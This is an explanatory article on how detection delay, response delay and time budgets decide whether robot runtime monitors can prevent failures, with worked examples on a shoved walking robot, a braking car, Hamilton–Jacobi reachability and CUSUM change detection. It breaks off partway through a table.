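# Detection Delay and the Time Left to Recover in Fast Robots

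## When an alarm comes too late: the sequence from fault to failure

A runtime monitor is software that watches a robot while it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. An alarm helps only if the robot can still act on it. A car that correctly recognises a pedestrian one metre ahead at motorway speed will still hit them. The same problem affects any machine that moves fast compared with its reaction time, including walking robots, drones, and robot arms that carry loose objects at full speed. Whether a monitor can prevent a failure depends on how long the robot takes to detect the problem and respond, and how long it has before no response would work.

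### Policies, monitors and fallbacks

Most robots run in a loop. Sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a controller turns the measurements into commands, and motors carry them out. Engineers can write the controller by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network, called a learned policy, to map sensor readings to actions. The training uses human demonstrations, trial and error, or both. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main kinds of learned policy, including the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

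A learned policy can behave unpredictably in conditions that its training data did not cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes several ways this can happen: a camera starts to blur, fog gets thicker than the designers anticipated, or the training data has gaps because some situations are too dangerous to record. A novelty detector monitors for these cases at runtime and raises an alarm when its inputs look unlike the data from training or normal operation.

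One such detector comes from Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*. Before deployment they run the training data through the finished policy once and record the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's activations just before its output. During operation each new observation produces activations f and a score:

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The score is the squared distance from the training average, scaled by how much the training data varied in each direction. The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. A high score means that the situation is unfamiliar, but a policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene or fail in one that looks ordinary. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also check whether successive action plans agree.

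After the alarm, a fallback controller takes over and starts a backup behaviour, such as braking, balancing or landing. The right behaviour depends on the machine. Gao and colleagues warn that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall, and cutting the power may release a load.

### From fault onset to visible failure

Suppose that someone shoves a walking robot, and that events then unfold as follows (the numbers are invented):

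| Event | Time after the shove |
|---|---|
| Fault onset: the shove lands | 0 ms |
| First measurable evidence: the tilt reading leaves its normal range | 80 ms |
| Alarm | 250 ms |
| Fallback command: the software has computed a balancing step | 300 ms |
| Last recoverable moment: after this, the balancing step no longer works | 400 ms |
| Physical effect: the motors begin to deliver the step | 450 ms |
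| Visible failure: the robot hits the ground | 950 ms |

The detection delay runs from fault onset to the alarm, here 250 ms. The response delay runs from the alarm until the fallback's commands act on the robot. Here 50 ms of computation and 150 ms of actuator response make 200 ms. The time budget runs from fault onset until the robot, still under its original controller, leaves the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the fallback avoids failure. That takes 400 ms. Subtracting both delays from the budget gives the slack:

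slack = time budget − detection delay − response delay = 400 − 250 − 200 = −50 ms

Rescue needs positive slack, which is the same as requiring that

detection delay + response delay < time budget

This robot falls, even though it is still half a second from hitting the ground when the balancing step takes effect. Detecting the shove 60 ms sooner would have prevented the fall, and so would reducing the motor lag from 150 ms to 90 ms.

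Lead time, the time from the alarm to the visible failure, is 700 ms in this example, even though the alarm comes 50 ms too late for recovery. It is the sum of the slack (−50 ms), the response delay (200 ms), and the time from the last recoverable moment to the failure (550 ms). A robot that takes a long time to hit the ground can therefore have a long lead time and no slack. Some monitors do not aim for lead time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which detects failures as they occur and does not try to predict them. That can be good enough when the robot can pick up what it dropped.

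### Where the time goes

Evidence of a fault may appear well after the fault occurs. *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot* (2023) separates abrupt faults, such as shoves, from incipient ones, in which the robot or its surroundings drift slowly away from normal. An abrupt fault tends to produce a strong signal at once but leave little time to recover. An incipient fault may leave many seconds, but for much of that time the signal can be too weak to tell apart from ordinary sensor noise.

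Designers also add waiting time on purpose. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports measured detection times for faults in a robot's onboard electronics. The system detected a hung neural processor in about 2 ms and a power brownout in about 38 ms. It took 52 ms to detect a lost heartbeat (the regular signal that shows a component is still running) and 2,010 ms to detect a sensor fault. Most of the delay in the last two cases comes from timers, which the designers set to 50 ms and 2,000 ms so that passing noise would not trigger false alarms. Two seconds may be acceptable where a redundant computer keeps working in the meantime, as it does in that design, but it is five times the shoved robot's entire time budget.

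Computation also adds delay. The monitor in *RoboMonitor* (2026) needs about 180 to 200 ms of inference for each window of observations, nearly half of a 400 ms time limit. On a real robot packing reels, it detected 15 of 18 failures and the robot recovered from 13 of them, so at least for this task, the delay usually left enough time to recover. The novelty score from Seligmann and colleagues takes far less extra time, with the full detector adding only 1 to 3 ms. But the score is computed from the policy's own activations, and one pass of the policy takes 77 or 136 ms depending on the model, so a new score cannot arrive much faster than that.

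Published latencies often cover only computation. *RESETTLE* (2026), which compares the monitoring and recovery latency of several robot systems, states that its totals leave out the rest of the response, so such a figure would not include the 150 ms of actuator lag in the shove example. To measure the full chain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes using one clock to timestamp the detection, the safety message sent over the wireless link, its arrival at the robot, and high-frame-rate video of the robot stopping. The plan calls for 20 to 30 trials per scenario where resources allow, with the worst case reported alongside the average.

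The worst case matters because one late response is enough for a crash. Gao and colleagues write the timing requirement as a probability:

Pr[L > D] < P_miss

Here L is the total time for sensing, preprocessing, inference, queueing, communication and actuation, D is the physical deadline, and P_miss is the share of late responses that the designers will tolerate. A robot with an average of 50 ms of slack still falls when a busy processor adds 60 ms of delay.

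Car engineers use a similar inequality under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) summarises it, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the "fault tolerant time interval". *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard's definition of this interval, which runs from the fault to a possible hazardous event, and reports that engineers currently use subjective judgement to decide when that event starts. A hazardous event normally comes after the last recoverable moment, where the time budget ends, so the interval is normally longer than the budget. The standard compensates by counting the reaction until the car is safe, whereas the response delay ends as soon as the brakes begin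 to act. Comparing the standard's longer interval with the shorter response delay would make a system look safer than it is.

### Recoverable by which fallback?

The 400 ms in the shove example applies to recovery using one specific balancing step. If the robot could also grab a handrail, it might have longer. Unless stated otherwise, "irrecoverable" means that the available fallback cannot recover the robot.

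In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored saved moments from 66 failed runs of a simulated robot arm and tried again from each. When the policy carried on as before, 14 of the 66 runs contained a moment from which the arm still had at least roughly even odds of success. That number rose to 34 when the arm could also use a short scripted recovery (pause, let go of any held object, back away, then resume). The other 32 runs had no such moment with either method. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the script did worse than carrying on, with 43 of 51 runs recoverable compared with 50 of 51.

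No fallback can prevent failure once the robot has left the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one possible control keeps it out of failure forever. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) describes a toy spaceship that crashes at state 5. At state 4 it has not yet crashed, but it is already in the backward reachable set, the states from which failure follows whatever the controller does.

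The chance of recovery can fall gradually as delay grows, so the recoverable set does not always have a sharp edge. In an experiment in *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), a simulated arm completed 73.3% of its tasks when recovery began on time. That fell to 65.8% with a delay of 10 time steps, 60.0% with 20, and 58.3% with 40. For tasks like these, defining the last recoverable moment requires choosing what chance of success counts as recoverable.

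A fault can also shrink the recoverable set itself, whereas a shove only moves the robot's state towards the set's edge. *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) maps every combination of control forces that a drone's rotors can produce. Removing any rotor shrinks this set of forces, and a drone with four rotors loses a whole dimension of it, so it can no longer control pitch and roll independently. *Design, Modeling and Control for a Tilt-rotor VTOL UAV* (2022) finds a similar loss in an aircraft that tilts its rotors between hovering and cruising, where one failed motor sharply cuts the forces and torques available in both modes.

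A state that was safe just before a fault may lie outside the recoverable set once the fault occurs. The time budget is then zero, and even a detector with no delay would not help. Only a different fallback or a wider margin before the fault could help. Engineers also have to compute the budget for the damaged machine, because a budget computed for the intact one will be too long.

### Preventing a failure and softening it

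An alarm with negative slack can still help limit damage. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that protects a humanoid robot during a fall rather than preventing the fall. The system runs alongside the normal walking controller and takes over only once a small neural network classifies a fall as unavoidable. A second learned policy then positions the body so that sturdy parts such as the torso take the impact instead of the head and hands. In tests with the Unitree G1, a full-scale humanoid, the system cut peak contact forces by 68.3% compared with unprotected falls and eliminated 99.3% of collisions involving vulnerable components.

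Softening a fall depends on lead time, because the robot must be in a protective posture before impact. The shoved robot had 700 ms of lead time, which left 500 ms to tuck in its head after the 200 ms response delay. Slack can be calculated the same way when the failure to avoid is the head hitting the ground instead of the robot falling. Head impact has its own recoverable set, and the robot reaches the edge of that set later, so the time budget is longer. A monitor can be too late to prevent the fall but early enough to prevent head impact, so any claim that it prevents failures should specify which ones.

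The fall predictor's training shows how easily softening a fall can be confused with recovering from one. Meng and colleagues needed to label when a fall becomes unavoidable, but found that the change is gradual and depends on the robot's dynamics. They labelled the first two-thirds of each recorded fall as safe and the last 100 ms before impact as falling, and excluded the part in between from training. These labels are sensible for softening a fall, but they do not mark the last moment when the robot could still recover, so there is no reason to expect the predictor to fire before then.

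### What accuracy scores leave out

Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one failed run and one successful run at random. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives the failed run the higher score, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To get a single score for a whole run, researchers can take the highest value that the monitor reached at any point:

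AUROC = Pr[max over time of s_failed(t) > max over time of s_successful(t)]

The maximum score does not show when it occurred. Two monitors for the shoved robot could reach the same peak score, one at 100 ms and the other at 940 ms, when the robot is almost on the floor. If each alarms at its peak, the slack is +100 ms for the first and −740 ms for the second, yet both monitors can have the same AUROC.

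In data from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed run lasted until a timeout at 220 steps, while successful runs typically finished in about half that. A score that measured only run length reached an AUROC of 1.000. A monitor that tracks how long the gripper has gone without moving noticeably scored 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 when the comparison was limited to an early window.

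The precision-recall curve, another common measure, also ignores when the alarm comes, so Seligmann and colleagues propose a replacement. It penalizes each failed run by the fraction of the run that passed before the alarm, gives a missed failure the full penalty, and weighs the result against precision. This rewards early alarms, but it measures earliness against the length of the run, so a monitor can score well without ever raising an alarm before the last recoverable moment. Seligmann and colleagues chose run length deliberately because marking a point of failure takes a lot of annotation and is somewhat arbitrary when the robot may retry.

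Early alarms are easy to get if false alarms don't matter. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) tested existing novelty detectors on a robot arm that carries a loose object on a flat plate at top speed. It identified the last time step at which an emergency stop keeps the object on the plate, and the moment when the object drops. In simulation, nine configurations caught every failure, with precision between 0.37 and 0.39 and accuracy equal to precision. This combination is possible only if a detector flags every run. The alarms came after 8 to 27% of the motion on average, which probably left time for a stop, but they would have stopped all the good runs too.

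## A braking car: computing the last moment at which recovery is possible

The 400 ms time budget in the shove example was invented, but for a car braking in front of an obstacle, the budget can be calculated with a few lines of algebra. Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) between concrete barriers when a tree falls across the road 90 m ahead. The driving policy does not recognise the tree and keeps the car at the same speed. The barriers prevent the car from steering around the tree, so it can only avoid hitting it by braking, and the brakes can decelerate the car at up to 6 m/s².

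### Stopping distance and delay

Two numbers describe the car at any moment: its gap d to the tree and its speed v. Under a constant deceleration a, the car stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/(2a). A car with a shorter gap than this hits the tree however hard it brakes. The edge of the recoverable set is the curve

d = v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. It has 15 m to spare, so its time budget is the 0.5 s it takes to cover them at constant speed.

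Now let δ be the total delay, meaning the detection delay plus the response delay. The car covers a further vδ before the brakes act, so the smallest gap from which it can still stop grows to

d = vδ + v²/(2a)

A United Nations formula for vehicles that cut in front of an automated car has the same two terms. For the fallen tree, different delays lead to these outcomes:

| Total delay | Gap when the brakes act | Slack | Outcome |
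|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 81 m | +0.2 s | Stops 6 m short |
| 0.5 s | 75 m | 0 s | Stops just touching the tree |
| 0.6 s | 72 m | −0.1 s | Hits the tree at 6 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 60 m | −0.5 s | Hits the tree at about 13 m/s |
| 3.0 s | 0 m | −2.5 s | Hits the tree at 30 m/s |

The impact speeds come from the rule that braking over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 2as. With 72 m left, that gives 900 − 2 × 6 × 72 = 36, and the square root is 6 m/s. Rearranging the rule shows how the impact depends on lateness, which is the amount by which the slack is negative:

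impact speed = √(2 · a · v · lateness)

Impact speed grows with the square root of lateness, so it rises fastest at first. An alarm only 10 ms late means an impact at 1.9 m/s. Impact energy grows in proportion to lateness, so every tenth of a second saved removes the same amount of energy, even when the car can no longer stop in time.

Lead time is especially misleading here. Suppose the 0.6 s delay consists of 0.4 s to detect the tree and 0.2 s to respond. The car then brakes for 4 s before it hits the tree, so the alarm comes 4.2 s before the crash but is still 0.1 s too late to prevent it.

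Designers can also solve the equation for speed. A car that can see 90 m ahead and has a total delay of 1.0 s must stay below 27.4 m/s to stop within that distance. With a delay of 0.6 s, the limit rises to 29.5 m/s.

### The viability kernel and the backward reachable set

The braking curve splits all combinations of gap and speed into the viability kernel and the backward reachable set, which have exact definitions that work for any robot. Let F be the set of failure states, which for the car means every state with a gap below zero, and let x(t) be the robot's state at time t. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define the viability kernel as follows:

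K = {x : there is a control for which x(t) is outside F at every t ≥ 0}

The matching definition of the backward reachable set is:

B = {x : for every control there is some t ≥ 0 at which x(t) is in F}

Without disturbances, B is the complement of K. A state lies outside K when no control keeps the robot out of F forever, meaning that every control eventually leads into F. For the car, K contains the states with d ≥ v²/(2a), and B contains all the others. Massiani and colleagues point out that a robot that leaves the viability kernel fails within a finite time.

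The complement rule needs a long enough horizon. Many programs compute which states lead to failure within a horizon of T seconds. In 2 s of full braking from 30 m/s, the car covers 48 m, so a calculation with T = 2 s marks only gaps below 48 m as lost. A car with a 60 m gap would pass this check and still crash. At 30 m/s, a horizon of 5 s is enough, because by then a braking car has either stopped or hit the tree.

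Terminology varies between papers. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use "backward reachable set" only for the states that lead to the target at exactly the end of the horizon, and "backward reachable tube" for those that lead to it at any time up to then. Safety analysis needs the tube, because a crash can happen before the horizon ends. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) also separates minimal sets, from which every control leads to the target, from maximal sets, from which at least one control does. The set B defined above is minimal. The maximal set for the tree would include every car on the road that could hit it by accelerating, so it is useless for timing an alarm.

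The two definitions come from different fields. Jean-Pierre Aubin, a French mathematician, set out viability theory in a 1991 book. The second edition, *Viability Theory* by Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), describes its subject as the adaptation of complex, uncertain systems to constraints, with examples from biology, economics, finance and robotics. Backward reachability in its present form grew out of differential games, in which two players steer the same system towards opposite goals. Bansal and colleagues illustrate it with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026), which presents a solver, credits the backward reachable tube to a 2005 paper by Ian Mitchell and colleagues. In the 2011 book, Aubin and his co-authors thank Mitchell and Claire Tomlin, another founder of the reachability approach, for discussions that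 led to the book's aircraft landing problem.

### A value for every state

Few robots have a boundary that anyone can derive by hand. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes a number for every state, called its value, and reads the boundary off the sign. Let ℓ(x) be the signed distance to failure, which is positive outside the failure set, zero on its edge and negative inside. The value function is

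V(x) = max over controls of [ min over time of ℓ(x(t)) ]

The inner minimum is the smallest margin from failure along one trajectory. The outer maximum is the largest value of that margin that any control can achieve. Some control keeps the robot clear of failure if V(x) is positive, but every control ends in failure if it is negative.

For the car, ℓ is the gap d, and the best control is full braking. The closest approach is then whatever remains of the gap when the car stops:

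V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a)

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives the same formula for a robot driving towards a wall. At 90 m and 30 m/s, the value is 15 m. A value of exactly zero means the car stops just touching the tree. Derajić counts this as safe, but *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) counts it as unsafe.

To find V for other robots, solvers work backwards from the end of a horizon T. Let V(x, t) be the best achievable closest approach between time t and T. It satisfies

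min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

H(x, ∇V) = max over u of ∇V · f(x, u)

Here u is the control at a single instant, and f(x, u) lists how fast each state variable changes under it. The gradient ∇V lists how steeply the value rises with each state variable. The dot product of ∇V and f(x, u) is the rate at which the value changes as the robot moves, and the Hamiltonian H is the best rate that any allowed control can achieve. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the shrinking time left in the horizon.

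The minimum in the equation covers two cases. If the closest approach still lies ahead, the value V stays constant along the best trajectory. If the robot is at its closest approach now, V equals ℓ(x). In both cases V cannot exceed ℓ(x), because the smallest distance from now on cannot be larger than the present distance.

The braking formula passes this test. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate u, with u between 0 and a. The value rises by 1 for each extra metre of gap and falls by v/a for each extra metre per second of speed. Multiplying out gives

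∇V · f = −v + (v/a) · u = −v · (1 − u/a)

Full braking (u = a) gives the best rate of change of V, which is zero. This satisfies the equation once the horizon is long enough that extending it no longer changes V. With weaker braking, V falls.

### How a grid solver proceeds

The usual solver stores V as a table. Derajić describes the steps:

1. Lay a grid over the state space, and set V equal to ℓ at every grid point.
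2. Estimate the gradient at each point from the values at its neighbours.
3. Find the control that maximises the Hamiltonian at that point.
4. Add the time step multiplied by H to the stored value.
5. If the result exceeds ℓ, replace it with ℓ.
6. Repeat until the table covers the horizon or stops changing.

At the grid point for 90 m and 30 m/s, the table starts at 90. The value does not yet depend on speed, so braking brings no benefit, and H is −30. A time step of 0.1 s lowers the entry to 87. Faster states now have lower values than slower ones, so braking helps, and H rises to −29.4. The next step lowers the entry to 84.06. The decline keeps slowing, and the entry settles near 15 once the calculation reaches back 5 s, the time the car needs to stop.

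The robot can then look up its value by interpolating between grid points, but with a coarse grid the result can make an unsafe state appear safe. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that standard algorithms for viability kernels are guaranteed to be correct only as the grid spacing approaches zero, so at any finite spacing they may label unsafe states safe. The paper's own method never does this, whatever the spacing, though it may label some safe states unsafe.

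### Turning metres into seconds

The monitor's time budget depends on both the 15 m margin and how quickly the robot is approaching the boundary, which depends on what the original controller does after the fault. The margin itself indicates how much the robot can tolerate. *The Boundaries of Walking Stability*, a 2018 study of simple walking models, finds that a robot farther from the boundary tolerates larger errors and disturbances.

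The formula −v(1 − u/a) gives the rate of approach for the car. If the policy holds its speed, u is zero, and the value falls by 30 m every second. If it happens to be braking gently already, the value falls more slowly. If it accelerates, u is negative and the value falls faster than the gap itself shrinks, because the stopping distance is growing too. From the same starting state, with the same 15 m in hand, the budgets are:

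| What the policy does after the tree falls | Time until the last recoverable moment |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 3 m/s² | 1.06 s |
| Holds its speed | 0.50 s |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² | 0.37 s |

With a total delay of 0.45 s, the car can still recover in the first two cases but not in the third. The time budget also depends on speed. A car with 15 m to spare has 1.5 s if it holds its speed at 10 m/s, three times as long as at 30 m/s.

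In general, the conversion requires a forward simulation that starts from the state at fault onset, runs the robot under its original controller with the fault present, and records the first time V reaches zero. Dividing the present value of V by its present rate of decline gives a quick estimate, but this can be inaccurate when the rate changes. The estimate is 1.0 s for the gently braking car, slightly less than the true 1.06 s, and 0.375 s for the accelerating car, slightly more than the true time. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, run a similar forward prediction on board a one-tenth-scale car to decide when a safety controller should take over.

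The hard part is predicting what the original controller will do. In unfamiliar conditions, a learned policy may hold its speed, brake or accelerate. A designer who assumes constant speed gets a budget of 0.5 s. A cautious designer would instead assume the fastest approach that the policy could plausibly produce.

### One fallback instead of the best control

The viability kernel assumes that the robot will choose the best possible control after the alarm. A real fallback follows fixed rules, and its recoverable set can only be as large as the kernel or smaller. Its value function has no maximum over controls:

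V_fallback(x) = min over time of ℓ(x(t)), with the fallback in charge

Such a value is much easier to compute, since a single simulation from state x gives the answer when there are no disturbances.

For a car that can only brake, a fallback that brakes as hard as possible recovers every state in the viability kernel. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) shows the same for a mass moving along a line, where a policy of maximum braking reproduces the stopping-distance boundary. Slightly weaker braking shortens the time budget considerably. At 5.5 m/s² instead of 6, the stopping distance grows from 75 to 82 m, and the budget drops from 0.5 s to 0.27 s. At a comfortable 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 150 m, so the fallback cannot recover the car from the moment the tree falls, although the car is still well inside the kernel.

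Proving that a fallback works can shrink the set further. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) considers a mass that must not cross a position limit and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². The method certifies a state if the fallback, which pushes away from the limit at full strength, brings the mass into a known safe region within 2 s without crossing the limit. A mass 0.6 m from the limit and moving towards it at 1 m/s needs only 0.5 m to stop. After 2 s of the fallback, however, it is back where it started, which is still outside the original safe region, so the basic method does not certify the state even though recovery is easy. The paper enlarges the safe region and obtains a noticeably larger certified set.

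A monitor that used the smaller set would sound the alarm early and interrupt the robot more often than necessary. But if a designer times the alarm by the viability kernel and the fallback cannot recover from every state in it, some alarms that seem on time will come too late. Humanoids' balancing controllers fall well short of the best possible control, so in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) learn the set of states from which one given controller can recover.

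### Worst-case disturbances

Wind, slopes and other road users also move the robot, and the controller cannot choose what they do. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats them as an opponent in a game. With w for the disturbance at one instant, the Hamiltonian becomes

H(x, ∇V) = max over u of [ min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) ]

The control raises the value as much as possible, and the disturbance then lowers it as much as possible. Over a whole trajectory, the disturbance may depend on past and present control but not on future control. The disturbance gets this advantage because a guarantee has to cover whichever possible disturbance is worst for the chosen control. As Bansal and colleagues explain, the advantage does not mean that the wind reacts to the driver.

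A positive value now means that the controller can avoid failure under any disturbance within the allowed limits. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) calls the resulting safe set the discriminating kernel, or the viability kernel when there is no disturbance.

Suppose that a disturbance can push the car forward with an acceleration of up to w_max. In the worst case it cancels that much of the braking, and the boundary becomes

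d = v²/(2(a − w_max))

A downhill slope of 10% reduces the car's braking deceleration by about 1 m/s². At 30 m/s the stopping distance is then 90 m, so the car with the fallen tree ahead has no time budget left. If w_max exceeds 6 m/s², the disturbance can overpower the brakes, so no gap is long enough and the safe set is empty.

No real slope does that to a car, but a model with many disturbances can produce the same result by assuming that all of them are at their worst at once. Feng and colleagues avoid worst-case disturbances because assuming them for a humanoid would leave an impractically small set. The alternative is to model disturbances as random and compute the probability of recovery, which gives up the guarantee against the worst case.

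### Faults that change the boundary

Every formula so far assumes that the solver used the right dynamics. Suppose the fault is a leak in the brake lines rather than a fallen tree, and the car can now brake at only 5 m/s², one sixth less than before. Its true stopping distance from 30 m/s is 90 m, which leaves no margin. A monitor that still uses 6 m/s² would report 15 m and half a second to spare.

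If the leak halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles to 150 m. Braking from 90 m then ends in an impact at 19 m/s, even with no detection delay. To address this, designers can compute a separate set for each fault they foresee. That works if the monitor can identify which fault has occurred, but a novelty detector detects only that something is unfamiliar. Until the fault is identified, the safe choice is to assume the weakest brakes among the plausible cases.

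An obstacle that the robot has not yet seen causes a similar error, because the computed set leaves it out. Derajić states the required assumption that the robot must stay outside the backward reachable set of every obstacle its sensors have not yet revealed. This constrains speed and sensing range, and no improvement in the value function can replace it. The condition covers only obstacles that the robot registers once they come into view. A policy that sees the fallen tree without recognising it needs extra margin for the detection delay.

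### Too many dimensions for a grid

The car has two state variables. With 100 grid points for each, the table has 10,000 entries. A table for six variables would have a trillion entries and take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and one for the 12 variables of a basic drone model would have 10²⁴ entries. Derajić puts the practical limit for grids at five or six variables, with computation times of seconds to minutes. Even below that limit, the table must be recomputed for each new obstacle layout, which is too slow for a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves.

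Splitting the problem into parts helps for some machines. Bansal and colleagues report calculations that do this for drone models with 6 and 10 variables, where some variables affect each other only through a few shared ones. For the many robots without this structure, researchers now mostly train neural networks to approximate V.

Derajić's networks compute a value function from the currently visible obstacles fast enough for the control loop. The network learns a nonnegative correction, which the program subtracts from the distance to the nearest obstacle to get V. For the car, the correction is the stopping distance. To train networks for robots with up to 13 state variables, Derajić replaces the grid with a search over extreme controls. The search can ignore intermediate controls because, for many robots, the Hamiltonian is largest when each control is at one of its limits, as it is for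 the car under full braking.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains the value function one time window at a time, working backwards from the end of the horizon. It reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, for which a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10¹⁶⁰ entries. The method also handled a small racing car whose network input had more than 16,000 dimensions.

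### What a learned value no longer guarantees

Unlike an exact solution, a trained network can get the sign of the value wrong at any state of the model, and an error in the value is also an error in time. If the network has learned a stopping distance of 70 m at 30 m/s instead of 75 m, it overstates the time budget by 5/30 s, or 0.17 s, which is a third of what the car has. Derajić's subtraction ensures that the network never labels the inside of a known obstacle safe, but it does not prevent this mistake.

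Tabbara (2025) points out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that the learned value at a state may also differ from what the learned fallback achieves from that state. Tabbara bounds the difference with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on test cases to set a margin that will cover a chosen share of new cases. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) also give a probabilistic guarantee rather than a certain one. They use sampled states to certify a deliberately small safe set, then add back some of the excluded states during operation using local checks. This raised the success rate in simulated drone races.

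Two other approaches try to control the direction of the error. *ConDR* (2026) constructs an approximation whose backward reachable tube contains the whole true tube, so its errors can make the alarm earlier but not later. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) searches for states that a trained network wrongly labels safe and retrains the network on them. The resulting safety filter had no violations in experiments with real autonomous racing cars. This is good evidence for those cars on those tracks, but it comes from tests, and the search for errors is probabilistic.

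A probabilistic certificate that is right for 99.9% of sampled states may have its errors concentrated near the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. Errors there matter most for a monitor, because that is where the last recoverable moment lies. The guarantee also depends on the robot meeting states like the sampled ones. A fault can put the robot in a state unlike them, and a novelty alarm is a sign that this may have happened.

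## A shifting sensor signal: how long a novelty detector must wait

The car had half a second to react to the fallen tree, a limit set by the car's dynamics. Whether a detector can react within that time depends largely on sensor noise. Suppose a robot compares a sensor reading with its model's prediction 50 times a second. In normal operation, the difference is pure noise with an average of zero. When a fault begins, the average jumps to a new value and stays there. A shift of 1 means that the average has moved by one standard deviation of the noise.

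The simplest detector sounds an alarm whenever a single reading passes a threshold. If the designers accept one false alarm an hour, only one normal reading in 180,000 may pass it. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, this requires a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations. After the signal's average shifts by 1 standard deviation, a reading must land 3.4 standard deviations above the new average to trigger the alarm. This happens about once in 2,900 readings, so the average wait is 58 s. Lowering the threshold to 2 standard deviations cuts the wait to 0.13 s, but the detector gives a false alarm about once a second.

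### Adding up the evidence

A single-reading threshold ignores the past. After the fault, readings tend to be slightly high, and a detector that adds them up can notice this much sooner. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey it along with its many successors. CUSUM needs two probability densities, f₀ for readings in normal operation and f₁ for readings after the fault. It repeats four steps:

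1. Take the new reading x and compute its evidence, ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]. This is positive if the reading is more likely after the fault than before it.
2. Add the evidence to a running total W.
3. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Sound the alarm if the total has reached a threshold b.

The first three steps fit in one line:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

For Gaussian noise and a shift of size δ, the evidence is δx − δ²/2. With a shift of 1 this is simply x − 0.5, as in this invented example:

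| | Reading | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| After the fault | 1.6 | +1.1 | 1.5 |
| | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.8 |

None of these readings is unusual. Normal noise exceeds 1.9 more than once a second, but it rarely keeps the total rising for long.

The evidence averages −0.5 per reading in normal operation, so without the reset the total would fall to about −90,000 in an hour. After a fault, it would take another hour to climb back to zero.

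### The shortest possible delay

After the fault, the evidence averages +0.5 per reading. This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how easily one reading can tell the two conditions apart:

D = average of ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] over readings after the fault

For a shift of δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2.

In 1971 Gary Lorden, an American mathematician, set out the problem of finding the fastest detector. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes the formulation. Let γ be the mean number of samples between false alarms. Among all detectors that keep γ above a chosen limit, the best one has the smallest average delay in the worst case, meaning the worst onset time and the worst run of readings before it. Lorden proved that for large γ no detector can beat

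delay in samples ≈ ln(γ)/D

and that CUSUM achieves this delay. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is the best detector for any γ, not just in the limit, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts. Both results assume independent readings and known densities f₀ and f₁.

The formula reflects CUSUM's worst case, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out is a total of zero at fault onset, since the total cannot be lower. From there, the total must climb to the threshold, and a threshold of ln(γ) is high enough to meet the false-alarm limit. The total gains D per reading on average, so the climb takes about ln(γ)/D readings.

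At 50 Hz with one false alarm an hour, γ is 180,000 and ln(γ) is 12.1. The delays are:

| Shift | D | CUSUM | Single-reading threshold |
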